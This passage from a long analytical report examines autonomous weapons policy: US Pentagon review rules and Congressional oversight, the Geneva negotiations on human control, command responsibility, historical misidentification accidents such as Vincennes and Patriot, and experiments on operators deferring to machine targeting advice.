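In 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, US defence officials stated that no weapon had yet needed senior review. That could mean the military was not developing weapons of this kind. It could also mean that developers designed weapons to fit the exemptions, or that the services classified borderline weapons as semi-autonomous.

Later information has been scarce. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service noted that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing or had developed lethal autonomous weapons. Just Security found no reports that the US military had deployed offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but it also found no direct official denial.

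Official descriptions of the policy can be misleading. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". But the directive sets out a procedure for approving weapons that attack without further action by an operator. When the 2023 update came out, Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who oversaw it, told Breaking Defense that it did not prohibit any particular weapon.

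Congress has gradually demanded more information. Its annual defence acts now require the Pentagon to report changes to the directive within 30 days and to send the defence committees a yearly report, through 2029, on lethal autonomous weapons that it has approved and deployed. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), section 1061 of the act for fiscal year 2026 also requires the Pentagon to send the committees an unclassified notice within 30 days of each waiver. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and estimate the waiver's length. A classified annex can contain the details.

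The Pentagon doesn't have to notify Congress before it uses the weapon, so the first strikes could come weeks before Congress learns of the waiver. It also doesn't have to report that a waiver has lasted longer than expected. Basumallik and colleagues recommend requiring updates when this happens and regular reports on waivers without an end date. John Ramming Chappell of the Center for Civilians in Conflict goes further. Writing to Responsible Statecraft about waivers in national security bills, he argued that when AI could kill civilians with little human intervention, it would be better for Congress to vote on whether the military may use a system. Congress might take too long in an emergency, so a possible compromise is a short waiver that expires unless Congress extends it.

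### What Congress may put into law

A defence secretary can rewrite a directive but needs Congress to change a statute. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, attributes the Senate's recent interest in legislating to growing unease over the Trump administration's changes to Pentagon policy on AI. In February and March 2026, the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic for refusing to remove contractual safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. After Trump ordered the directive rewritten in June, Democratic Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS he feared the Pentagon would move too fast without considering the consequences. Horowitz was less worried about the update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but he supported a law that makes people central to decisions about force.

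The Senate Armed Services Committee completed its version of the fiscal 2027 defence bill on 10 June. Liang explains that this version would write the existing review process into law. Weapons would have to let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control, and would have to record the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The target selection records would serve much the same purpose as the traceability provision that was dropped from the Geneva text in September.

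A near-miss database could improve on the 3/n rule, because near misses are more common than disasters. If a munition locks onto civilian trucks 20 times and an operator stops it each time, testers learn a lot without anyone dying. But the database depends on operators noticing and reporting the errors, and no one may be able to do that when an autonomous munition flies out of radio contact.

The House committee approved a less detailed version on 5 June. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and require procedures for identifying the people who authorise, supervise and stop an attack. It would also extend the policy to AI that recommends targets or helps to plan operations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The present directive covers the weapon, so even a thorough review of a munition would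 not correct an error in the target list. NOTUS reports that early in the war in Iran, the United States struck a girls' school that its data had labelled as a military facility, apparently because the data were out of date.

The Senate version doesn't mention the waiver, and Basumallik and colleagues consider it unclear whether the waiver would survive. Both versions would still permit autonomous weapons that kill people. In March the Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin (2026) announced a stricter bill, which would ban the Pentagon from firing autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation. In July members of both parties introduced another bill that would put requirements for human oversight into federal law, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

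The House Armed Services Committee released the final text of the fiscal 2027 defence bill on 8 December 2026 (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). Basumallik and colleagues had warned in July that any provisions on autonomous weapons in the final text might differ substantially from the committees' versions. The June provisions are therefore a guide to what the two committees wanted, not to the law.

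### Who does the testing

The Senate's proposals would give more work to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which the Pentagon has been cutting. The office checks whether major weapons work in realistic conditions, independently of the officials who buy them. In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to Liang.

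The armed services also run their own tests, so these cuts don't reduce all testing by the same proportion. But a programme manager whose career depends on delivering a drone on time has less reason than the independent office to look for situations in which it would attack an ambulance. The office is most useful for finding such cases, which take time and imagination to devise. The House Armed Services Committee has proposed a central repository of places and equipment for testing, along with regional test hubs. These could make trials easier to arrange, though someone would still have to design the trials and judge the results.

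Time is also short. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo that sets October 2027 as the date for a new autonomous warfare command to begin operating. In a January 2026 strategy memo, Hegseth argued that moving too slowly with AI is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI whose behaviour doesn't fully match its users' intentions. He may be right if an enemy is about to gain a decisive advantage. But even if a system passes every test, cutting the number of tests from 3,000 to 300 raises the lowest failure rate they can rule out from 0.1% to 1%, and civilians in another country may bear the extra risk.

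Congress has ordered a separate assessment of the Pentagon's AI models, with a framework due by June 2027 and assessments of major systems due by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues point out that only systems with at least 500 users a year count as major. A targeting model used by a few special-forces teams might have fewer users than that, even if it chooses targets for hundreds of munitions.

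### Are reviews enough without a new treaty?

Governments that oppose a treaty can make a reasonable case for relying on reviews. International humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate weapons, and Article 36 already obliges most states to check new weapons against that rule. Reviewers know how a particular munition works and can set conditions for it, such as approving it only for use at sea. They can respond to a new type of sensor in months, whereas the Geneva talks have taken more than a decade. Reviews don't require trust between rivals. Horowitz argues that armies also have their own reasons to want weapons that work.

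However, that self-interest protects some people better than others. If a munition attacks the soldiers who launched it, they will report the fault the same day and their army will want it fixed. If it attacks farmers' trucks far behind enemy lines, the army may never find out, or may decide to accept a few mistaken strikes in order to destroy more tanks. Reviewers who work for the same army would have to insist on a standard that their commanders may not want.

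Supporters of a treaty also point out that few states are known to conduct reviews, that each state sets its own standard, and that outsiders can't see the results. Governments could address some of these problems without a treaty by training reviewers in other countries, agreeing on a minimum number and variety of trials, and publishing summaries that omit secret performance data. So far they have shown little interest in publishing anything, and a treaty wouldn't necessarily change that.

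A treaty could add most by limiting the targets these weapons may attack. To approve a munition that attacks any truck of a certain shape, reviewers need evidence from towns, farms, refugee columns and roads where the enemy has disguised its vehicles, and much of that evidence will be out of date once the enemy changes its disguises. A munition that may attack only warships at sea raises far fewer of these questions, and a few thousand well-chosen trials might answer most of them.

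## Human command: legal duties and accident investigations

A munition can pass a weapon review for attacks on tanks in open country, but each use still requires a decision whether to launch it at a particular place and time. Nearly every government in the Geneva talks agrees that a human should make that decision, but they disagree about how much that person has to know and how long before the strike the person may decide.

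Suppose a brigade commander wants to send eight loitering munitions against tanks hidden in a valley. Under careful human command, the order names the officer who authorises the launch and limits the attack to tanks inside a box three kilometres wide during the next half hour. The rules of engagement, which tell troops when they may use force, forbid a launch while refugees are on the valley road. The operator has trained on this munition, knows that it sometimes confuses tracked tractors with tanks, and may abort a dive without asking permission. If a munition hits a tractor, investigators secure the recordings and establish what each person involved knew.

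These measures depend on time and fresh information. If one operator supervises ten munitions and each finds a possible target once a minute, the operator has an average of six seconds per target. *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* (Varella, 2025) describes Human Rights Watch's argument that a kill switch gives meaningful control only if the operator has time to use it, and that limits on a mission become less useful the further ahead officers set them. For example, a commander who checked at dawn that a valley was empty doesn't know whether it is still empty at noon.

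Paragraph 36 of the draft that went into the final Geneva session in September 2026 contained most of these measures. Human Rights Watch urged governments to keep them in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), and the ICRC had warned in August that the text must not lose this level of detail.

The final report omits the June draft's limit on the number of attacks, according to *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) in the South Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21 (한겨레21). It also omits the rule against a weapon substantially changing its targets or mission parameters without human approval. Turkey still referred to a provision on mission parameters a few hours before the adoption, so negotiators probably removed or reworded it very late.

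The magazine also reports that the Geneva text no longer expressly bans using a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. Israel had objected that the law requires only a reasonable assessment of the information available before an attack, because surprises are common in battle. Austria replied that the ban had been in the draft for years without complaint and only reflected existing law. If Austria is right, commanders still have the same duty under the general rule against indiscriminate attacks, but the text no longer explains what that duty means for a weapon that selects its own targets.

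### Three phrases for human control

Campaigners usually demand "meaningful human control", a phrase popularised in 2013 by Article 36, a British organisation named after the treaty article on weapon reviews. Its *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) argues that states must not permit any weapon without such control, and supports counting a weapon as autonomous if it needs only nominal human input after activation. An operator who approves every target without looking would not meet this standard. The ICRC also uses the phrase, most recently in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement from the week of the November conference.

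The US directive instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The chair's drafts in Geneva used the compromise wording "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Varella, Austria and Belgium supported this wording in May 2025, although they preferred "meaningful", while Israel, Russia and the United States opposed it.

Pakistan has given perhaps the clearest explanation of how judgement differs from control. Judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive and whether the attacker has taken every feasible precaution. Control is the ability to act on those decisions, for example by starting, changing or stopping an attack. An officer may correctly judge that a weapon's dive should be stopped but lack a working radio link to stop it, or may have a working link but not know what is on the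 ground.

The same attack by a Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, can be judged differently depending on which of the three phrases is applied. According to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a Harpy in autonomous mode circles over a region for up to nine hours, compares the radar signals it detects with an onboard library of enemy radars, and attacks the source of a match. Suppose an officer sends one over the outskirts of a city for the full nine hours. Lawyers have approved the plan, and scouts have found no civilians near the known radar sites. In the eighth hour, the enemy parks a mobile radar beside a school, and the Harpy dives on the radar.

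This attack could pass under the American phrase. The directive doesn't require anyone to approve each target, and the officer exercised judgement before the launch. But the Department of Defense also expects people who authorise or operate such weapons to use appropriate care, so whether the attack passes depends on whether nine hours was a reasonable period. The attack fails under "meaningful human control" as Human Rights Watch interprets it. At the May 2025 meeting, the organisation said that people should exercise control at the time of an attack, because they can compare the military advantage with the harm to civilians only then. Nobody made that comparison after the radar moved beside the school.

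What the Geneva phrase requires depends largely on the surroundings. The ICRC told the same meeting that the phrase requires people to keep control over the weapon's effects, but not to have direct physical control of the weapon at all times.

| Phrase and interpretation | Nine hours over a city's outskirts | Twenty minutes over empty desert |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate levels of human judgment (US directive) | Can pass if the officer's judgement before launch was reasonable | Passes |
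| Meaningful human control (Human Rights Watch) | Fails, because nobody assesses the attack when it happens | Doubtful, since the decision still comes before the attack |
| Context-appropriate human judgement and control (ICRC) | Probably fails, because people and vehicles keep moving | Probably passes |

None of the phrases has an agreed definition, so other governments could fill in this table differently. Even the general in charge of Army Futures Command misread American policy in 2021, saying that it required a person in any decision to use lethal force against a human. As CSIS points out, the policy contains no such requirement.

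The American delegation cited this kind of confusion in arguing against the Geneva phrase. It said combining judgement and control in "a single package" would allow more interpretations, and that negotiators should agree on specific measures instead. South Korea had similar worries, and Australia agreed that existing law does not separately require human control. Britain accepted this too, but replied that people can't comply with the law unless they can make informed judgements and control a weapon's effects. When the chair revised the draft for 2026, he moved the phrase from the part about existing law to the part about duties specific to these weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*.

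The American argument is partly right, because an officer can obey a half-hour limit more easily than an instruction to keep control "meaningful". But "appropriate" is just as vague as "meaningful". According to 한겨레21, the American delegation also opposed one of the draft's more specific rules in September because it considered the rule redundant. That rule would ban the use of weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit.

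The adopted text refers to "control and human judgement". Portugal and Pakistan wanted "human judgement and control" because the new word order could allow a machine to exercise the control. Human Rights Watch had asked for "human" to apply to both words for the same reason. Under the loosest reading, software that keeps a drone inside its boundary would count as control even if no person could intervene. Turkey said before the adoption that the words set no new legal standard.

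### When a commander commits a crime

Courts developed command responsibility for officers who let their soldiers commit atrocities. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, prosecutors have to prove several things about a military commander:

- The commander had effective control over the forces.
- Those forces committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction, as a result of the commander's failure to control them properly.
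- The commander knew about the crime, or should have known in the circumstances.
- The commander did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it, stop it or report it for prosecution.

If a drone unit keeps sending munitions at ambulances and its major watches the videos and does nothing, Article 28 fits well because the operators are committing war crimes and the major has failed to stop them. The rule is narrower for civilian superiors, such as defence ministers. Prosecutors have to show that the superior knew about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

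Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes commanders responsible for crimes committed by their subordinates. It does not apply when software misidentifies an ambulance as an armoured carrier and no soldier meant to attack an ambulance. The International Criminal Court can try only human beings, and most of its crimes require intent and knowledge. The munition cannot commit a crime, so there is no subordinate's crime to attribute to the commander. Prosecutors would have to charge the commander directly, for example with intentionally attacking civilians.

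That charge could succeed if the commander used the weapon to kill civilians. It is harder to prove if the commander knew only a failure rate. Suppose tests show that a munition attacks a civilian vehicle on one in 50 flights over a town, and a commander launches 100 of them. The chance of at least one such attack is about 87% (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), so the commander can expect an attack on civilians without wanting it or knowing who the victims will be. The Rome Statute treats a person as intending a result if they know it will occur in the ordinary course of events, and lawyers could argue over whether 87% is enough. With ten launches the chance is about 18%, and a conviction for intentional attack looks unlikely even if the same defect kills civilians. The commander may still have broken the law on precautions or indiscriminate attacks.

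A commander's distance from the troops can also affect liability. In 2016 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba for crimes by troops he had sent to the Central African Republic. Two years later the appeals judges acquitted him, partly because the trial judges had paid too little attention to how hard it was for him to investigate from another country. A commander whose munitions fly far behind enemy lines could make a similar argument, although that commander would have chosen a weapon that is hard to supervise.

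The United States, Russia, China, Israel and Turkey have not joined the Rome Statute, so their commanders answer mostly to their own courts. National military law can be stricter than the Statute, but the military has to be willing to prosecute its own officers. American law, for example, can punish a service member who carelessly neglects a duty, without proof that they intended to harm anyone.

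### Is anyone responsible for the machine's choice?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that highly autonomous weapons would leave nobody to hold responsible for some deaths. In his view, the programmers might be to blame for carelessness, but not if they had warned the army about the machine's limits, or if the machine learned to do things they could not predict. The commander might accept the risk when ordering the machine into battle, but Sparrow thought that the more the machine chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the commander for those choices. The machine itself can't be responsible because nobody can meaningfully punish it. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, since fighting a war justly requires that someone can be responsible for the deaths.

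Sparrow had in mind machines that learn from experience and act for reasons of their own, so his argument applies less to a Harpy, which compares radar signals with a list that people gave it. If a Harpy attacks a radar on that list, it doesn't seem unfair to blame the people who wrote the list and launched the weapon.

Human Rights Watch put the argument in more legal terms in *Mind the Gap* (2015). It pointed to the difficulties with criminal intent and said civil lawsuits would rarely fill the gap in accountability. Governments often have immunity, American law gives military contractors considerable protection, and a family in a war zone can seldom afford to sue a foreign manufacturer. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) goes further, arguing that meaningful responsibility is possible only if people have meaningful control over the weapon.

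The usual reply is that someone always chose to use the weapon. The military lawyer Michael Schmitt, among others, argues that a person can be responsible for an attack without controlling each engagement. An officer who lays mines beside a school is responsible for doing so, even without knowing who will step on them. States are responsible too, and a victim's government can establish this without proving criminal intent. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work* describes an earlier attempt to find consensus that the law places duties on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, and that all of them remain responsible at all times. The disagreement persists, and ThePrint reported from Geneva in 2026 that some delegations want new rules to close "supposed accountability gaps".

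Both sides are partly right, because they mean different things by responsibility. A state can be responsible for an unlawful strike even if no individual is guilty of a crime. Criminal law also doesn't punish every honest mistake by a human gunner. This gap in criminal responsibility would matter much more if autonomous weapons turned many deaths that used to involve a careless or malicious person into accidents for which no one is guilty. Governments could reduce the gap by making it an offence to launch a weapon without checking its approved uses, and by compensating victims without requiring them to prove fault. Neither measure resolves Sparrow's moral objection, since paying compensation is not the same as someone being to blame.

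Naming a responsible person in advance may not ensure real human control. In June 2026 a US Senate committee adopted an amendment by Senator Mark Kelly that was meant to guarantee "ultimate human responsibility" in the use of force, according to Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026). Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Georgia, told the journal that without ways to hold people accountable, the provision might preserve only the appearance of human control. NOTUS notes that the Senate bill didn't specify what human judgement would look like.

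The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they take the blame when a system fails, even though they had little control over it, much as the front of a car absorbs the impact of a crash. An operator with six seconds per target could easily end up in this position. Blaming the operator would also not fix the software. Jovana Davidovic, who studies military ethics at the University of Iowa, told the journal that developers' decisions matter more as a system becomes more autonomous, so a serious investigation has to include them.

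### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and guided missiles to them. About seven minutes after take-off, Captain Will Rogers authorised firing two missiles at what he believed was an Iranian F-14 fighter. They hit the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

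Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US military's investigation, could compare the crew's memories with the ship's recorded data. The Airbus was climbing, and its transponder was sending a civilian code. But one operator also picked up a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because he had left his equipment focused on the airport after the airliner moved away. After the crew labelled the aircraft an F-14, several of them reported that it was descending towards the ship. A sailor checked the airline timetable but overlooked the flight, which was running late. The ship sent repeated warnings, mostly on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive.

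Aegis had measured the altitude correctly, but its large screens did not display it. Operators had to compare numbers on a small display over time to see whether the aircraft was climbing. Fogarty concluded that "stress, task fixation, and unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. The captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides, which was also tracking the aircraft, judged that it was not a threat.

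The investigation recommended better displays. The navy later funded research on how crews make decisions under stress, but it did not discipline Rogers. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting legal liability. The payment supports the claim that a state can answer for a mistake even when no court convicts anyone, although it came only after nearly eight years and a case that Iran brought before the International Court of Justice.

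Autonomous software using the recorded altitude would not have shown the airliner descending, but it might have accepted the false military code just as readily as the crew did. Aegis did not select the airliner as a target, so the case is evidence about computer-assisted human command. It shows that an identified commander, rules of engagement, warnings and a person's final decision can all be in place and still fail together if they rely on the same mistaken identification.

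### Patriot crews and allied aircraft

The Patriot, an American air-defence system, automated more of the target identification. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait detected a British Tornado returning from a mission. Its software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the crew believed it was heading for them. With about a minute to decide, they fired and killed both airmen, Kevin Main and David Williams.

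The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry (2004) found several failures. The software's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad. The Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed without the aircrew realising, and the battery did not have the codes for one of the identification modes. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so it lacked a wider picture of the airspace. The battery's crew had trained more to react quickly to general types of threat than to recognise false alarms. The board found that they followed their rules of engagement. It also found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

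On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed the US Navy pilot Nathan White in an F/A-18 over Iraq. This time the crews believed they were facing a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending to prepare them while the crew assessed the threat. But the system was in automatic mode, so making the launchers ready allowed it to fire. The officer had the authority to hold fire and apparently meant to, but did not realise the order would launch the missiles.

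The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust its software. The board recommended involving operators more, with changes to software, displays and training, and improving the identification of friendly aircraft. More involvement would help only if operators had the time and skill to question the computer's output, which depends partly on automation bias. John Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for decades, argued in 2017 that the army still had not prepared crews well enough to supervise such a system.

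The battery was heavily automated because a ballistic missile can leave a crew too little time to discuss what it is, and waiting could kill the people the battery protects. But in Iraq there were thousands of friendly aircraft for every enemy missile, so a procedure suited to a mass missile attack created a large risk for allied pilots. A commander could have used a slower procedure for most of the campaign and kept the faster one for real missile alerts.

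### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007, during a South African army exercise at Lohatla, a 35-millimetre Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun swung sideways and fired into neighbouring positions before anyone could stop it, killing nine soldiers and injuring more than a dozen. Because the gun could work with a computerised fire-control system, reporters at first suspected its software, and some called it a robot cannon.

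The army's board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. According to findings the defence minister presented in January 2008, a small pin in the gun's traversing mechanism had sheared, and the barrels swung out of their safe arc. The case is therefore poor evidence about machines that choose targets, although writers on autonomous weapons often cite it that way. It is better evidence about abort authority, since the soldiers around the gun had no time to stop it. Any useful precautions had to be taken before the first shot, such as inspecting the pin, fitting physical stops to keep the barrels away from other crews, and leaving more space between the guns.

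### Recent cases

An accident with Aegis in the Red Sea shows that the problems of 1988 persist. On 22 December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg mistook an American F/A-18 returning to its carrier for an incoming missile and shot it down. Both aviators ejected and survived. The navy's investigation, released in December 2025, criticised the captain's decision to fire and described poor coordination, gaps in training and problems with identification equipment. As on the Vincennes, people decided to fire under pressure with a confused picture of the sky, but the Gettysburg's crew had recently faced real missile attacks.

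The 2026 strike on a girls' school near an Iranian military base was far deadlier, killing 175 people according to Small Wars Journal, but the public evidence about software's part in it is weaker. The journal reports speculation that an AI model was involved, and an argument by the technology scholar Kevin Baker that outdated information led the Maven Smart System, a targeting program, to identify the school as a target. Baker blames the people who failed to update the database and those who built such a fast system. His account is plausible, since the site had been part of a military compound until 2016 at the latest, but it is commentary, not an official finding. Maven also helps people choose targets, so the case he describes is closer to the Vincennes than to an attack by a drone that selects its own targets. CSIS argues that such software should count as part of a weapon system, which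 would bring it under the same rules.

### Why accidents do not give a failure rate

Investigators can reconstruct an accident in detail, but they usually have no comparable record of the times when nothing went wrong. The Patriot is a partial exception. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties and nine engagements of Iraqi missiles. The Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 sorties. Those two shootdowns made up 18% of its 11 engagements. The rate per sortie is closer to the danger for a pilot on a given flight, while the rate per engagement is closer to the chance that an engagement was a mistake. Neither rate shows what would happen in a different war, with fewer allied aircraft in the air or an enemy trying to confuse the radar.

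Accident reports can also make ordinary conditions look like causes. Suppose investigators find that crews were under stress in nine out of ten accidents. If crews were also under stress in nine out of ten uneventful engagements, the finding is not evidence that stress made accidents more likely. Fogarty had good evidence that the Vincennes crew misread correct data, but he could not observe how many other stressed crews had read theirs correctly. Investigators also know the outcome, so a warning that seems obvious in their report may have been one of dozens on the screen at the time.

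Organisations that investigate themselves may be tempted to stop at a convenient cause, such as one operator's mistake or a broken pin. Giving independent investigators access to the recordings would help prevent this. In the Geneva talks, a representative of the University of Nottingham defined traceability as recording, preserving and being able to reconstruct a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour, according to 한겨레21. Much of that information was preserved on the Vincennes because the ship survived, whereas a loitering munition is destroyed when it dives on its target.

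## Experiments on people who supervise machine targeting

Experimenters, unlike accident investigators, can estimate how often people trust a machine's wrong identification, because they know the right answer and control when the machine is wrong. In most of these experiments, people identify a target, see the machine's answer and can then change their own.

### Random advice about whom to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments in which participants played the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with one for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its own answer, and then participants answered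 again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that a mistake could kill children.

The robot's answers were random. It introduced itself as fallible, but participants did not know that its advice was worthless.

The first experiment had 135 participants from a university, and their initial answers were right 72.1% of the time. When the robot disagreed with them, they switched in 58.3% of cases, and their accuracy fell to 53.8%. The second experiment had 423 online participants. They switched in 67.3% of disagreements, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing. In both experiments, people almost never changed an answer that the robot had confirmed.

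The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-size robot in the room was no more persuasive than a projection of it. Online, participants deferred to a talking humanoid in 67.9% of disagreements and to a machine that showed its answer in a text box in 65.1%. Making a targeting screen look less human would therefore probably do little to reduce deference.

Switching could be reasonable, since an unsure person has good reason to listen to a second opinion. Participants who switched had been only about 49% confident in their first answer, compared with 66% for those who held firm, and nobody told them during the task whether they were right. The robot disagreed often enough to suggest that something was wrong, though few people would work that out while deciding whether to fire. If a person and a robot are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they should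 disagree in 32% of rounds (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), but this robot contradicted people in half of them.

People seem to resist an AI's influence better when they can see the answer for themselves. The Australian Army Research Centre describes experiments from 2024 in which people decided whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without AI that interprets images. In simple scenes, where participants trusted their own eyes, the AI had no significant effect on their choices. But armies want such software largely for scenes that people find difficult, and Holbrook and colleagues found the most deference in those scenes.

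### Friend or enemy aircraft

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was obscured and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most of these rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether its advice was right.

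People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. This figure is not comparable with the 58% in the drone experiment, because it includes rounds in which the advice agreed with their first answer. If the advice contradicted people half the time and they changed their answer only then, they did so in about 46% of disagreements. The 23% also includes changes that corrected a real mistake, so it measures how much the advice influenced people, not how much harm it did.

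Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and use of it into one index. They estimated that, with AI advice, people in the middle of the index switched 25% of the time, compared with 20% for those at the bottom and 16% for those at the top. They suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. If so, a short introductory course could make recruits more deferential than no course. But the survey compared different people at one time, so it can't show how anyone changes as they learn.

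Participants who were less skilled at the task switched more often after AI advice. Those who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score. Harder rounds raised switching by about three percentage points.

### Are volunteers a fair substitute for trained crews?

These results may not apply to military operators, because students and online volunteers risk nothing. A radar operator may have spent months learning one system's typical mistakes, and a wrong decision could kill people the operator knows. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task bears no resemblance to real military target identification and was not particularly stressful. Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of the public by arguing that identifying aircraft is a job for fairly junior personnel. They saw no reason to expect soldiers to do it differently.

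Their later research suggests that soldiers may differ from the public. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice about 8% of the time and the comparison group about 18%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI.

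This comparison is good evidence that results from the public can overstate how much future officers defer, but weaker evidence that military training made the difference. The cadets were at an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries and had answered three years earlier, before AI chatbots became part of everyday life. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of practice answers right, compared with 52% for the public. Background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice in this comparison, so there is little support for the idea that AI lessons explain the difference.

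Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44% of trials, about as often as the public (45%). This tendency, called algorithm aversion, can be as dangerous as deference if the machine has correctly recognised an airliner. But the figures probably overstate it, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was already right and changed nothing would then count as rejecting the advice. The cadets completed 1,180 easier rounds, and four-ninths of these, or about 524, should have included AI advice, which is close to the 516 rounds that Kahn and colleagues analysed.

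Other experiments found that cadets are easier to influence on moral questions. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), cadets played drone operators who had to weigh the presence of enemies against the risk of collateral damage. One AI adviser was aggressive and another was conservative, and their advice influenced the cadets' decisions in morally difficult cases. The cadets also reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either adviser.

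*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on 62 American cadets who had worked with a robot or a human adviser for three months. The cadets chose between five options in an imaginary war, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, 30 cadets changed their choice. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again. The robot and the human were about equally persuasive, so the cadets seem to have been deferring to advice in general. But every cadet received advice, so some may have changed their answer only because the researchers asked again.

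These results suggest that cadets are fairly good at rejecting a wrong identification they can check, but less consistent when deciding how much civilian harm a target justifies. The law on proportionality requires the second judgement, which nobody can settle by looking at a picture.

Senior officers say they are cautious about AI. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI that helps with strategic decisions. They trusted it more when it had non-lethal uses, some human control and international oversight. Lushenko argues that this contradicts claims that soldiers defer to machines uncritically. However, the officers were answering questions about hypothetical systems, and people with sensible views about AI can still defer to it when they have six seconds to decide.

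Real operations also add strains that these cadets did not face. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, people searched for undersea threats using software that pointed out possible targets. They relied on it to a reasonable degree even when tired, but fatigue made them more confident in their false alarms. The Patriot crews who shot down allied aircraft in 2003 also had military training. It would be a mistake to expect trained crews to give way to the machine in 58% of disagreements, or to assume that they rarely would.

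The usual design may understate the danger for some weapons, because participants had to make an active choice in every round, whereas the supervisor of an "on the loop" weapon allows an attack by doing nothing. Kahn and colleagues note that their experiment could not measure failures to act when a machine gives no warning.

### How many wrong attacks a supervisor prevents

Suppose a machine selects 10,000 targets and misidentifies 5% of them. Without a supervisor, it would attack 500 wrong targets. A supervisor who catches 80% of the errors would reduce that to 100. One who usually defers to the machine and catches only 20% would reduce it to 400, even though both supervisors have the same formal role and must approve every strike.

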